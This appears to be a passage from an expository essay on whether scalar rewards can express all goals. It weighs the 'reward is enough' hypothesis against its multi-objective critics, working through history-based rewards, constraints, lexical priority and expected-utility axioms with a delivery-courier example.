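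Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the fifth axiom too and recommend a richer state. If the state includes the first number, a reward of 1 for choosing its opposite produces the best policy. But this reward does not reproduce the whole objective, because a penalty for variance also breaks independence. The objective scores a certain 1 above a certain 0. Mixing each equally with a certain 0 reverses the order, because an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while a certain 0 still scores 0. No utility over histories can rank gambles this way, so a designer has to work out the best policy first and then reward it.

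### Running totals as a general method

The enriched state that the courier needs has a name in more recent work. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call it stock augmentation. The stock is a running total of past rewards plus a starting value that the user chooses. With discounting, it follows the rule

new stock = (old stock + latest reward) ÷ γ

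The division keeps past and future rewards on the same scale, since rewards count for less the later they arrive. The stock can also be a list of totals, one for each kind of reward. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the technique in 2011 for agents that need to avoid very bad outcomes.

Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent with the stock in its state can maximise the average of a function f of its final total without the rest of its history. If the task ends within a fixed number of steps and has no discounting, almost any f works. With discounting, multiplying all totals by γ must not change which gamble is better. For tasks that may never end, their guarantee also requires that f have no jumps and a limit on its steepness, though they do not know whether the limit on steepness is necessary. The smaller of two totals meets all these conditions, so the courier's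 utility works even in an endless task, as long as the town discounts the parcels too.

They also extended the recipe of Bowling and colleagues. Without discounting, the reward is f(new stock) − f(old stock), so the sum telescopes as before. The agent now has to remember only one number for each objective instead of its entire past, which makes the defence considerably more practical. They also proved that no reward of this kind can represent an objective that is not the average of some f, such as one that treats every chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable. Their planning method can still handle that objective in tasks that end.

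The same construction is relevant to the critics' claim that animals do not have a single reward. In Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 model, an animal tries to keep several internal quantities near their ideal levels. Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that the reward in this model is the change in f, where f measures how close the animal is to its ideal state. Food therefore gives a large reward to a hungry animal and a small one to a full animal, and a single number reflects all of the animal's needs. This shows that a creature with many needs could have a single reward, but it doesn't show that any real animal does.

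To test the method, Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent and trained it on grids of 16 squares and on the video game Pong. The agent had to reach whatever total its starting stock specified, rather than score as much as possible. On one grid, squares gave rewards of 2 or −1, and the same trained agent aimed for totals between −8 and 7. Its average totals were close to the targets, such as 6.95 for a target of 7 and −1.85 for a target of −2. On other grids, it became more or less cautious as the researchers changed its risk preference.

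The agent did less well when it had to balance a minimum score against speed. With a minimum of 1, the best policy needs at most 8 steps, but it took 11.6 on average. In Pong, the agent came close to targets from −4 to 2 but averaged only 2.26 when the target was 4. The researchers had shortened each Pong episode from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds because discounting left later points with little effect on the total.

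These experiments support enriched states more than scalar reward. The agent learned the probabilities of different totals and applied f itself when choosing what to do, rather than receiving f(new stock) − f(old stock) as its reward. In the test that balanced score against speed, it received two separate numbers at each step and a function for combining them, which is very close to the design that Vamplew and colleagues recommend. The theorem shows that a single reward could express the same objective, but the experiments did not include an agent trained on one. Ávila Pires and colleagues say that reward is not always the simplest tool for expressing a goal, even where the reward hypothesis holds.

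### Goals that belong to the designer

The reward can also depend on things that the agent cannot record for itself. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the agent's own observations are enough to compute the reward, from objective goals, where a designer observes the world separately and sends the agent a number. The designer may see much more than the agent does. For example, if the courier has no camera that can recognise paving, the town can watch the pedestrian zone with its own cameras and reduce the reward each time the courier enters.

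Theorem 4.1 still holds in this setting if the five axioms apply to the designer's preferences over what the designer observes. Those observations can include extra memory, such as a reward bundle. Bowling and colleagues expect that a weaker version of the fifth axiom would then cover every preference a bundle can express, but they do not prove it. This setting matches the 2021 paper best, since Silver and colleagues never ask the agent to compute its own reward.

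Starting from histories also helps when the designer doesn't know exactly which environment the agent will face. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know exactly where Bob will be working. A utility over histories does not depend on the environment. If the town can say how good every possible day would be, the recipe gives a reward that it can still use after the streets change.

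However, a record at the town hall does not help the courier decide what to do. Suppose the district that has parcels in the morning varies at random, and the courier does not remember where it has been. A southern delivery in the afternoon then earns 1 per parcel on some days and nothing on others, and the courier cannot tell which. The reward expresses the town's preference correctly, but the courier needs its own record of the morning to act on it.

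## The reply that the hypothesis is about how intelligence arises

Defenders can also reply that the critics answered a different claim. Vamplew and colleagues looked for goals that a single number cannot capture, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a goal that is captured by one.

The reward hypothesis is that for every goal there is a scalar reward that expresses it, so one inexpressible goal would refute it. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is roughly that, for many scalar rewards, an agent that maximises one of them well in a rich enough environment will have the abilities that make up intelligence. An inexpressible goal does not refute that. Even if no reward could make the courier put the pedestrian zone strictly before its parcels, a courier rewarded only for parcels would still have to learn its way around town.

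Conversely, even if a reward could express every goal, a courier alone on an empty grid would never need language, whatever its reward.

### Evidence for the reply in the 2021 paper

Silver and colleagues chose the word "enough" to contrast their view with the practice of giving each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. They argue that a single goal is better because it explains why an ability exists. An animal, for example, learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten. "Enough" therefore means that a theory of intelligence can do without a separate goal for each ability, which need not imply that one number can capture everything people might want from a machine.

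The footnote that warns against confusing the two hypotheses supports this reading. In it, Silver and colleagues say their own hypothesis is about "the abilities that arise implicitly from the pursuit of any one such goal", so they take the goal as given.

In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues cite the 2021 paper's reference to Sutton's reward hypothesis as evidence that the newer hypothesis is about scalar reward. That reference is in this footnote, one sentence before the warning. It does support their narrow point, because rewards represent the goals in question, and Silver and colleagues define rewards as scalar. But they leave out the warning, so someone who read only the post would not learn that Silver and colleagues had explicitly separated the two hypotheses.

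Silver and colleagues also grant that a designer can in principle produce any behaviour by choosing a reward to fit it, such as one for each correctly identified object or each grammatical sentence. They call their own hypothesis "much stronger". The squirrel learns to recognise nuts because it is hungry, without being rewarded for recognising them. In this passage, the power of reward to encode behaviour is only a starting point, and the interesting claim is that abilities appear without anyone having chosen a reward to produce them.

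Silver and colleagues expect intelligence to arise from maximising many different rewards. A squirrel might maximise its survival time or its reproductive success, or minimise its pain, and in each case it would need to perceive, move and handle objects. A kitchen robot might maximise a healthy-eating index or its user's approval, and would need much the same abilities for either. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". They use the pebble collector to argue against the idea that only a carefully constructed reward could lead to general intelligence. The example supports their argument because the reward is so trivial, and they do not recommend collecting pebbles as a goal.

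The clearest misreading in the exchange is the critics' reading of the lists of possible rewards. Silver and colleagues offered the rewards as alternatives, any one of which would be enough to produce the abilities. The critics cite the squirrel and the kitchen robot as evidence that multiple objectives are everywhere, and infer that an agent with a scalar reward must either pursue one of these competing objectives or combine them.

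A commenter on the forum post by Vamplew and colleagues complained that the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis are "deeply uninterested" in the structure of real reward signals, natural or designed. The commenter thought this unhelpful for AI safety. But as a description of the paper, the complaint supports the defenders, because anyone proposing how to specify objectives would have had to take an interest in what those objectives contain.

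### Evidence for the critics in the same paper

The section that presents the hypothesis begins with the claim that rewards are "sufficient to express a wide variety of goals". Silver and colleagues then write that they have "all the ingredients" for their main point, so the expressive power of rewards is one of those ingredients. If rewards could express only a few goals, maximising reward could explain only a few kinds of intelligence.

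A defender can answer that "a wide variety" is less than "all". Silver and colleagues make the claim about all goals only when they describe the reward hypothesis, and there they use the word "speculates". So their own hypothesis can still hold if a few goals can't be expressed as rewards.

"Reward is enough" treats rival theories in a way that is harder to reconcile with the reply. It objects to the theory that brains work to minimise surprise because this does not provide an intelligence that people could direct towards "a broad diversity of different goals". It also objects that learning from human examples cannot produce an intelligence able to optimise for non-human goals. If a theory of intelligence has to allow for a broad range of goals, the critics are entitled to ask how broad a range scalar reward allows.

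The critics' best evidence, the passage that treats multi-objective learning as a special case, is less clear than it looks. The same list of special cases includes objectives specified by a "human-in-the-loop", but earlier in the paper Silver and colleagues say that human feedback, from thumbs-up buttons to questionnaires, can determine an ordinary reward. They seem to be listing problems that researchers often formulate separately, including some that a scalar reward can handle. Still, their remark that solving the general problem also solves its special cases depends on what scalar rewards can express.

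Silver and colleagues also have a practical ambition. They write that if their conjecture about learning agents is correct, it offers "a complete pathway" to implementing artificial general intelligence, and they invite other researchers to join them. Anyone who does so has to choose a reward for the agent, and knowing that almost any reward might produce intelligence does not help them choose. It is easy to separate how a squirrel's intelligence arises from what it should pursue, because nobody has to choose a squirrel's goals, but this is much harder with a machine that someone intends to build.

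### How the defenders have explained themselves since

Sutton discussed the paper with the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a month before the critics released their preprint. Hanson asked whether the paper should have covered how agents build internal models of the world. Sutton answered that it could not, because the paper was about the problem, not methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

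Sutton was drawing a different distinction from the one in the defenders' reply, although the two sound similar. He used "the solution" to mean the models and methods that an agent uses to obtain reward. He added that reward is "enough of the specification of the problem" to drive the agent to create a model. So in Sutton's account, reward specifies the agent's objective, but he leaves open which objective a designer ought to choose. Defenders should therefore claim only that the hypothesis doesn't cover how to choose objectives, since it does assume that a reward specifies whatever objective the agent has.

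Sutton also told Hanson that he believes the reward hypothesis, though it took him many years to become comfortable with it. He thinks the things people say they want, such as a big car, a house and good relationships, are all strategies for obtaining one reward, and that the world forces people to trade them off. He was less certain whether valuing knowledge for its own sake means that reward has several dimensions ("Maybe, but maybe not"), but he said he would keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could. The critics were therefore right about what Sutton believes, but his belief in both hypotheses does not make them the same.

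Courses at McGill University, where Precup teaches, have also treated the two hypotheses separately. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a slide deck from 2022, gives each hypothesis its own slide but formalises only the reward hypothesis, as the claim that for any task and any environment, there is a reward function that realises the task in that environment. The proofs that Markov reward cannot express some tasks count against this claim if reward has to be Markov. The slides present no result against the reward-is-enough hypothesis. One of their sample tasks is to reach a goal safely and "avoid lava at all costs", which sounds very much like a norm that takes strict priority.

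The 2025 McGill slides on the paper by Silver and colleagues add that the hypothesis may hold for "many simple reward signals in many environments". The last slide raises the question of whether anyone can find the right reward functions and answers that this is "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances, citing the 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues. That paper also proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, so the answer depends heavily on the circumstances. If many simple rewards lead to intelligence, a reward function can be right or wrong only for some further purpose, such as getting the agent to do what its designer wants.

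Sutton was more direct in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the reward function of a general, human-level agent would be. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton replied. He said it might be winning for a chess player, nuts for a squirrel, or pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general. He added that the reward function should also include a component for understanding the environment better. Earlier in the interview, he had called having a goal "the essence of intelligence". Together, these remarks mean that an intelligent agent needs some goal, but no particular one.

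Silver and Sutton come closest to making the reply in print. They repeat the argument that a single reward signal may be enough for broadly capable intelligence if an agent optimises it very effectively. They concede that pursuing one signal does not "on the surface" appear to give people a general-purpose AI they can reliably steer. They treat steering as a further problem and sketch one way to solve it.

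In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and outputs a scalar reward, which the agent learns to maximise. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or use exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network so that it chooses and combines the signals better. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the signals from the environment below it. They add in a footnote that one can regard the feedback as a single reward forming the agent's overall objective.

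The courier's network might start by rewarding only parcel deliveries. When people complain about a robot driving between café tables, the network could learn to subtract reward each time the robot enters the pedestrian zone. But people complain only after the robot has entered, and nothing in the sketch ensures that staying out of the zone takes strict priority over delivering parcels.

The design partly resembles the critics' proposal because the environment supplies many separate signals and people can change how the system combines them. The main difference is that the network merges the signals before the agent receives its reward. Silver and Sutton describe reality as presenting "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards", in contrast to the single, precise rewards of simulated problems.

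In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton do not cite Vamplew and colleagues, but they discuss the paperclip maximiser. They suggest that signs of human concern could lead the system to change its reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for one another when they see bad results, and they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also warn that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, a problem for a method that relies on people noticing mistakes in time.

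### Which of the critics' claims the reply meets

The reply works best against the claim that scalar rewards cannot express some utilities. The hypothesis does not require a reward for every utility. To the extent that critics present the claim as a refutation, then, the charge of misreading is fair. The claim is still a good objection to the statement that solving the general problem also solves multi-objective ones.

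The claim that scalar rewards cannot express some goals would also matter to the hypothesis itself if intelligent creatures had such goals. Silver and colleagues hold that a squirrel's abilities serve to maximise some reward. Suppose that squirrels put avoiding hawks strictly before finding nuts, and that no scalar reward can express this priority. The squirrels would be no less clever, but the hypothesis would explain the purpose of their abilities only approximately at best.

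The critics did not misread the hypothesis when they argued that some abilities inherently involve several objectives. They quote it accurately and go through the 2021 paper's abilities one at a time, accepting some and disputing others. Both sides accept that looking out for predators takes time and energy, but they disagree about whether an animal needs separate rewards to manage them well. Only evidence about what single-reward agents learn can settle this. The critics would also need to show more than an advantage for vector rewards, because one objective could still be enough even if several make tactful language "far more likely", as they write.

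The dispute about animals is also about facts. Silver and colleagues distinguish evolution, which they say maximises reproductive success, from an individual animal's learning, which may maximise "an intrinsic reward signal" that serves this end. The critics draw almost the same distinction but believe the animal has many intrinsic rewards.

The two sides also agree about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that popular accounts often treat as reward itself. Sutton told Hanson in the AIhub conversation that dopamine signals a change in how much reward the animal expects, and the critics say it signals an error in predicting reward. They add that this signal drives learning about many different needs. They also accept that part of the brain may represent something like a common currency for those needs, but point out that how much each need counts varies with hunger and thirst. This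 does not rule out a single reward, since the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model varies in the same way. Saying that the critics misunderstood the hypothesis does not address these points, and defenders need the biological evidence to support their view.

The claim about changing priorities falls partly outside the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly, but they treat these as subgoals that serve one overall reward, as when an animal forages, fights or flees depending on circumstances. Sutton similarly told Patel that a person lives in one world, and that chess and Atari games are different situations within it. Such an agent has to adapt when its situation changes, but the hypothesis does not require it to adapt when someone replaces its reward.

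Vamplew and colleagues are concerned with that kind of replacement because people's preferences can change quickly, as they have on climate change and public health. They acknowledge that an agent could keep what it had learned about how the world works, but argue that it would still need considerable experience of the new reward before it could act well. This is mainly an objection to using such an agent to serve people. It counts against the hypothesis only if intelligence includes the ability to take on a new overall purpose immediately.

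The reply does not refute the critics' alignment claim, because they make it while granting that scalar reward may be enough for general intelligence. Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn the reward is a more relevant answer, but its success depends on how well feedback can correct the agent, which is a separate question from how intelligence arises.

The defenders' best textual evidence strengthens the critics' concern. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent's capacity for intelligence is often "orthogonal" to its goal, meaning that very different goals can lead to similar abilities. If so, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its goal is good. For example, if almost any reward can produce a capable courier, then a reward that leaves out the pedestrian zone probably can too.

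## Which priorities a history-based reward can and cannot express

A designer who can base the courier's reward on its whole history has a great deal of freedom. But the courier still maximises an average, and this limits what any reward can express. Write V(A) for the expected total reward of a gamble A. If a coin that lands heads with probability p decides between gambles A and C, the value of the toss is

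V(pA + (1 − p)C) = pV(A) + (1 − p)V(C)

This holds whether the reward depends only on the latest step or on everything the courier has ever done.

Independence and continuity follow directly. If A has a higher value than B, replacing A with B in the toss lowers its value by p × [V(A) − V(B)], whatever C is, so mixing cannot reverse the ranking. If B's value lies between those of A and C, the toss has the same value as B when p = [V(B) − V(C)] / [V(A) − V(C)]. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) write in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that a scalar reward satisfies independence "by construction".

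Memory can therefore help with goals that break only the fifth axiom, such as the town's wish to judge each day by its worse-served district, but not with goals that break independence or continuity. Goals of the latter kind may still be reasonable, but a defender of history-based reward has to accept an approximation of them or argue that they are not really goals.

### Preferring a coin toss to both of its outcomes

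The two-district courier could toss a coin each morning to choose a district. This policy scores 5 if the town judges averages (SER), which is more than any of the three fixed plans, but 0 if the town judges each day separately (ESR).

Suppose a history-based reward assigns x to a day in the north and y to a day in the south. The average reward of the toss is (x + y)/2, which cannot be more than the larger of x and y. So no history-based reward can rank the toss above both a day in the north and a day in the south, as the first town does.

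That town's preference violates the independence axiom. The town is indifferent between a day in the north and a day in the south, since both score 0. But an equal mixture of north and south is the coin toss, which scores 5, while an equal mixture of south and south is just a day in the south, which scores 0.

This is a better example for the critics than a front that bends inwards, because SER is the usual criterion in their field. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls SER "standard in the literature" and uses an example to show how much it can differ from ESR. One policy's average return is one and a half times another's on both objectives, but the first policy's scalarised return is zero in every episode.

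The right criterion depends on the situation. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026), which Vamplew co-wrote, recommends SER for a company that edits many videos a day and ESR for a patient who undergoes a treatment once. If the utility function is a weighted sum, the two criteria are equivalent.

Mertens and colleagues also observe that SER assumes enough time for the averages to materialise. This gives defenders a partial answer, because those averages will show up in a long enough history. Suppose the town keeps one record for a working year of 364 days and pays the courier for the smaller of the two districts' yearly totals. A courier that alternates between districts delivers 1,820 parcels to each, or 5 a day. One that tosses a coin every morning gets about 4.8 a day by this measure, since the tosses rarely split evenly. Both do better than dividing each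 day between the districts, which gets 4. A history-based reward can therefore recover most of what the town wanted from SER, and it favours alternating over tossing a coin.

Fairness is harder to reward in one-off decisions. Suppose the courier has a single dose of medicine and a patient in each district needs it. Many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to choose either patient outright, but a reward that depends only on who gets the medicine cannot favour the toss. The designer could record the toss and reward it, but this changes what counts as an outcome.

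Mertens and colleagues also argue that one problem can involve several timescales. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances each day for a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives an average daily dose of 17.5, and the other two would receive 28 and 56. Immediate harm rises most steeply at a dose of 25, which is a reason to give this task to the most skilled worker every day. But 30 such days add up to 525, and monthly harm rises most steeply at 400, which is a reason to rotate the workers. The example also includes long-term harm, which they treat as a matter for SER.

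They conclude that existing multi-objective methods leave a gap because each applies the utility function on only one timescale. A history-based reward can add the daily harm to the monthly harm, since both depend only on what has happened. Long-term harm is hard to express in such a reward only if the company judges it by expected doses instead of the doses in a longer record.

### Limits on averages

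Constrained decision processes raise a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with an environment in which two actions, L and R, produce four possible histories:

| History | Total for the task | Total for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximize the expected task total while keeping the expected total for the limit at 0 or above. Any gamble that meets the limit is better than any that does not.

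LL breaks the limit because its total is −1. An even chance of RL or RR averages exactly 0, which meets the limit, so it is better than LL.

Mixing each option equally with RR turns the first into an even chance of LL or RR, which averages 0 for the limit and 0.5 for the task. The second becomes a one-quarter chance of RL and a three-quarters chance of RR, which averages 0.5 for the limit and 0.25 for the task. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing LL now does better on the task. The preference has therefore reversed, which violates independence.

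The same thing can happen to the courier with the pedestrian zone. Suppose the town allows an average of one entry a day. Taking one short cut a day brings 12 parcels and 1 entry, while taking short cuts all day brings 20 parcels and 4 entries, so the town rejects the second plan. Now suppose the courier follows its chosen plan on a random quarter of days and goes the long way round on the rest, delivering 8 parcels with no entries. Short cuts all day now average 11 parcels and 1 entry, while the single short cut averages 9 parcels and a quarter of an entry. The town now prefers the plan it rejected, because the days without entries bring that plan's average down to the limit and it still delivers more parcels.

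Constrained goals can break continuity as well, although the example that Bowling and colleagues print for this contains a slip. They use RR as an option that breaks the limit, but their own table gives it a total of 1. They also mix the wrong pair of options. The example works if LR is the worst option:

- **Best:** an even chance of RL or RR, which averages 0.5 for the task and 0 for the limit.
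- **Middle:** an even chance of LR or RR, which averages 0 for both.
- **Worst:** LR for certain, which breaks the limit.

Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle option. But any chance of LR, however small, takes the average for the limit below 0, so the mixture ranks below the middle option. With no chance of LR, the mixture ranks above it. No mixture is therefore equal to the middle option, and continuity fails.

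Such limits can also make it best to act at random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes an agent that may start in a left or a right state. In the left state, it can stay and earn nothing, or move and earn 1 for the task and −1 for the limit. In the right state, it earns 1 for both. Suppose that it starts on the left two-thirds of the time and that only its first step counts:

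| Behaviour in the left state | Average for the task | Average for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Move half the time | 2/3 | 0 |
| Always move | 1 | −1/3 |

If the average for the limit must be at least 0, the best policy is to toss a coin. Always staying is the only deterministic policy that meets the limit, and it earns half as much for the task.

Merging the two rewards with a fixed weight cannot make the agent prefer this behaviour. If both rewards count equally, moving earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying, so the agent has no reason to prefer the correct coin toss to always moving, which breaks the limit. With any other weight, it strictly prefers either always moving or always staying. Szepesvári calls the hope of solving the problem with a fixed weight "the scalarization fallacy". A learning algorithm can avoid the problem by continually adjusting the weight,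 raising it whenever the agent exceeds the limit. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems of this kind, but that methods for single rewards remain useful because the algorithm uses them.

A history-based reward still cannot make a random policy better than every deterministic one, because a random policy's expected reward is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that both ordinary reward maximisation and ESR always allow a deterministic optimum. They see this as a drawback for language models, which often need to give varied answers. Their alternative scores a batch of answers by its best answer under each of many possible reward functions, then averages those scores. If the functions are equally likely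 and each favours a different answer, the best policy gives all of these answers equally often. Precup, one of the four researchers behind the reward-is-enough hypothesis, helped to develop this alternative to maximising one scalar reward.

Hamidi and Deacon apply the argument to animals. They argue that an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" has a constrained goal, and that no scalar reward can represent it. If animals do have such goals, the reward-is-enough hypothesis cannot fully explain what their abilities are for.

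But the lethal limits that Hamidi and Deacon describe apply to the actual state of an animal's body, such as its temperature. The animal's history shows whether it crossed such a limit, so a history-based reward can penalize crossing it. The argument works only if animals ration their average risk, and the fact that an animal could forage half the time does not show that any animal rations risk this way.

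The town can use the same distinction. If it wants no more than one entry on any given day, it can pay nothing for a day with more than one. The only limits a history-based reward cannot express are those on the average number of entries or on the probability of exceeding one.

### Norms that depend on what might have happened

In the opposite-actions task, where Bob should act differently in two states, Miura's vector rewards set limits on averages. Each policy can be drawn as a point, positioned by how often it takes each action in each state, and each limit is a straight cut through the space of policies. One reward can separate the acceptable policies from the others only if a single cut can. The four policies here are the corners of a quadrilateral, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. The line joining the acceptable policies crosses the line joining the other two, so no single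 cut separates the pairs, but two parallel cuts do. Miura notes that tasks of this kind can break independence.

Memory repaired the task because one history contains both of Bob's choices. It does not help when each history contains only one. Suppose that the courier serves one customer a day, equally likely to come from the north or the south, and may ask for identification. The town wants equal treatment, so the courier should either ask everyone or ask no one. Let n₁ and n₀ be the rewards for asking and not asking a northern customer, and s₁ and s₀ the same for a southern customer. The four policies then earn, on average:

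| | Ask southern customers | Do not ask them |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask northern customers** | (n₁ + s₁)/2 | (n₁ + s₀)/2 |
| **Do not ask them** | (n₀ + s₁)/2 | (n₀ + s₀)/2 |

The two policies that treat customers equally have the same combined reward as the two that treat them unequally, so the equal policies cannot both earn more than the unequal ones. A single day's history does not show how the courier would have treated the other customer. A record of many customers would, which is another reason for the town to keep a long record.

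Other norms concern what an agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. They call such tasks modal, the philosophical term for what is possible or necessary. They prove that a Markov reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but that no Markov reward can express a modal task in every environment if the task really depends on what is possible.

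Their proof is about Markov reward, but histories have a similar problem. Suppose the courier drives down an alley and comes out at the far end. Its history may be the same whether or not it could have turned round halfway. A reward based on that history has to treat the two cases alike, unless the town also records how wide the alley is.

The 2022 abstract *The Reward Hypothesis is False* covers the same three kinds of task as Skalse and Abate: multi-objective, risk-averse and modal. It claims to disprove the reward hypothesis, but like theirs, its proofs concern only scalar Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate also require the scalar problem to have the same states as the original, which rules out enriched states. Their results on lexical priority and on limits therefore do not by themselves answer a defender who relies on memory, but the arguments from independence and continuity do.

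### Lexical priority without risk

In their response to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew and colleagues write that "lexicographic ordering cannot be represented as a scalar value". This claim is too strong. The classic proof, in Debreu's *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* (1954), requires the more important quantity to vary continuously.

To see why, suppose the town measures the exact time the courier spends in the pedestrian zone. Less time is always better, and parcels matter only to break ties. For every possible time, a day with a parcel must score higher than a day without one, so there is a gap between the two scores. Because less time is always better, the gaps for different times cannot overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible times. But a continuous range contains more numbers than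 there are fractions, so no such scores exist.

If the town counts entries instead, the problem disappears. It can use the score

u = −(entries) + parcels / (parcels + 1)

The second term is always less than 1, so no number of parcels can make up for an entry. Of the courier's three original plans, the long way round scores 0.89, one short cut scores −0.08, and short cuts all day score −3.05. A day with a thousand parcels and one entry scores about −0.001, slightly less than a day in the depot, which scores 0. This is the order that lexical priority requires, achieved without infinite penalties. The courier's reward at each step can be the change in u, as in the recipe from Bowling and colleagues.

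Zheng's *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* shows that a lexical ranking has a numerical form exactly when every quantity except the last is limited to countably many values, meaning values that could be numbered in a list. The number of entries is a whole number, so it meets this condition even if the town measures deliveries by exact weight.

Numerical scores can represent any complete and transitive ranking of countably many histories. If the histories are listed in any order, a history's score can be the sum of 1/2 if it ranks above the first history on the list, 1/4 if it ranks above the second, 1/8 if it ranks above the third, and so on. When one history ranks above another, its score includes every term in the other's score, plus at least the term for the other history itself, so it is higher. Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many observations and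 actions, and histories of finite length, so their histories are countable. When the courier knows exactly what each plan will lead to, a history-based reward can express any such ranking, including one with lexical priority.

### Lexical priority under risk

A single number cannot always express lexical priority. The reward hypothesis is about expected reward, and a score that ranks histories correctly may still misrank gambles over them.

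Suppose a fast route brings in 10 parcels but has a probability p of entering the pedestrian zone once, while a slow route brings in 6 parcels and never enters the zone. If avoiding any risk of an entry matters more than parcels, the courier should take the slow route whenever p is above 0. But the score above gives the slow route 6/7, or about 0.86, and the fast route an average of 10/11 − p, or about 0.91 − p, so the courier takes the fast route whenever p is below about 5%.

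A plain penalty has the same problem. If each parcel earns 1 and each entry costs W, the fast route earns 10 − pW on average and the slow route earns 6. The courier prefers the slow route only if W is greater than 4/p:

| Probability of an entry | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4,000,000 |

For any finite penalty W, the courier will take the fast route once the risk p falls below 4/W, so no finite penalty works for every p.

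A cleverer use of the courier's history cannot avoid this. Let F be the utility of a fast day without an entry, S the utility of a slow day, and B the utility of a fast day with an entry. The town prefers F to S and S to B. The courier will take the fast route whenever

p < (F − S) / (F − B)

The right-hand side is always greater than 0, so any history-based reward that correctly ranks a clean fast day above a slow one will also make the courier accept some small risk of an entry. Lexical priority rules out this trade-off, which continuity requires.

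Risk also brings back Debreu's obstacle. The probability of an entry can take any value between 0 and 1, so a town that compares risks first and parcels second gives priority to a continuous quantity. By Zheng's condition, no numerical score can represent that ranking, even one that isn't an average. The critics' statement is therefore right about gambles, although it is wrong about countable sets of histories.

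In 1954, Melvin Hausner extended expected utility theory to preferences that need not satisfy continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his result that a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some list of utilities represents it. To compare two gambles, one averages each utility separately and compares the averages in dictionary order. If continuity also holds, one utility is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

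This result supports parts of both positions. A preference that satisfies the other three axioms but not continuity needs more than one number, which gives the critics a rigorous case for vector reward. But the result also implies that lexical priority is the only thing a scalar utility cannot capture for preferences that satisfy those three axioms. The theorem doesn't cover limits on averages or SER with a curved utility function, because both break independence.

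### When a reward needs exactly two numbers

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition, which they call Safety First, under which two numbers are necessary and sufficient. The condition is that some outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. They also assume that the first three axioms hold throughout, that continuity holds among safe outcomes, and that at least two safe outcomes differ in value.

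Each safe outcome then gets the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the disaster gets (−1, 0). If entering the pedestrian zone counts as the disaster, the fast route averages (−p, 10(1 − p)) and the slow route averages (0, 6). The slow route ranks higher for every p above 0 because its first number is higher. If p is 0, the first numbers are equal and the fast route ranks higher because its second number is 10 rather than 6.

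In effect, the agent first compares options by their probability of staying safe, then breaks ties by the expected utility of the safe outcomes. In their illustration, an agent has four steps to move around a small map where some squares carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one square, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

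To extend this to rewards that arrive over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, the assumption that past events do not change how an agent compares possible futures. Let (v₁, v₂) be the pair for everything that happens after a step. If the step itself brings a reward r and does not end the task, the pair including that step is

(v₁, (1 + v₁)r + γv₂)

Here 1 + v₁ is the probability that the rest of the task stays safe, and γ is a multiplier, which may vary from step to step, applied to later rewards. If there is a 10% chance of a later disaster, a parcel delivered now counts as only 0.9 of a parcel, because a disaster cancels all reward earned before it.

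The agent also ranks all disasters as equally bad and is indifferent to anything that happens after one. This may be reasonable for a norm against killing someone, but it works poorly for the pedestrian zone, because once the courier has entered the zone, it has no reason to leave or to avoid entering again.

The norm in the original courier example, which ranks one entry above four, does not satisfy Safety First. Shakerinava and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers this norm, in which the first number can count entries. Each entry can then earn (−1, 0) and each parcel (0, 1), as in the courier's original vector reward.

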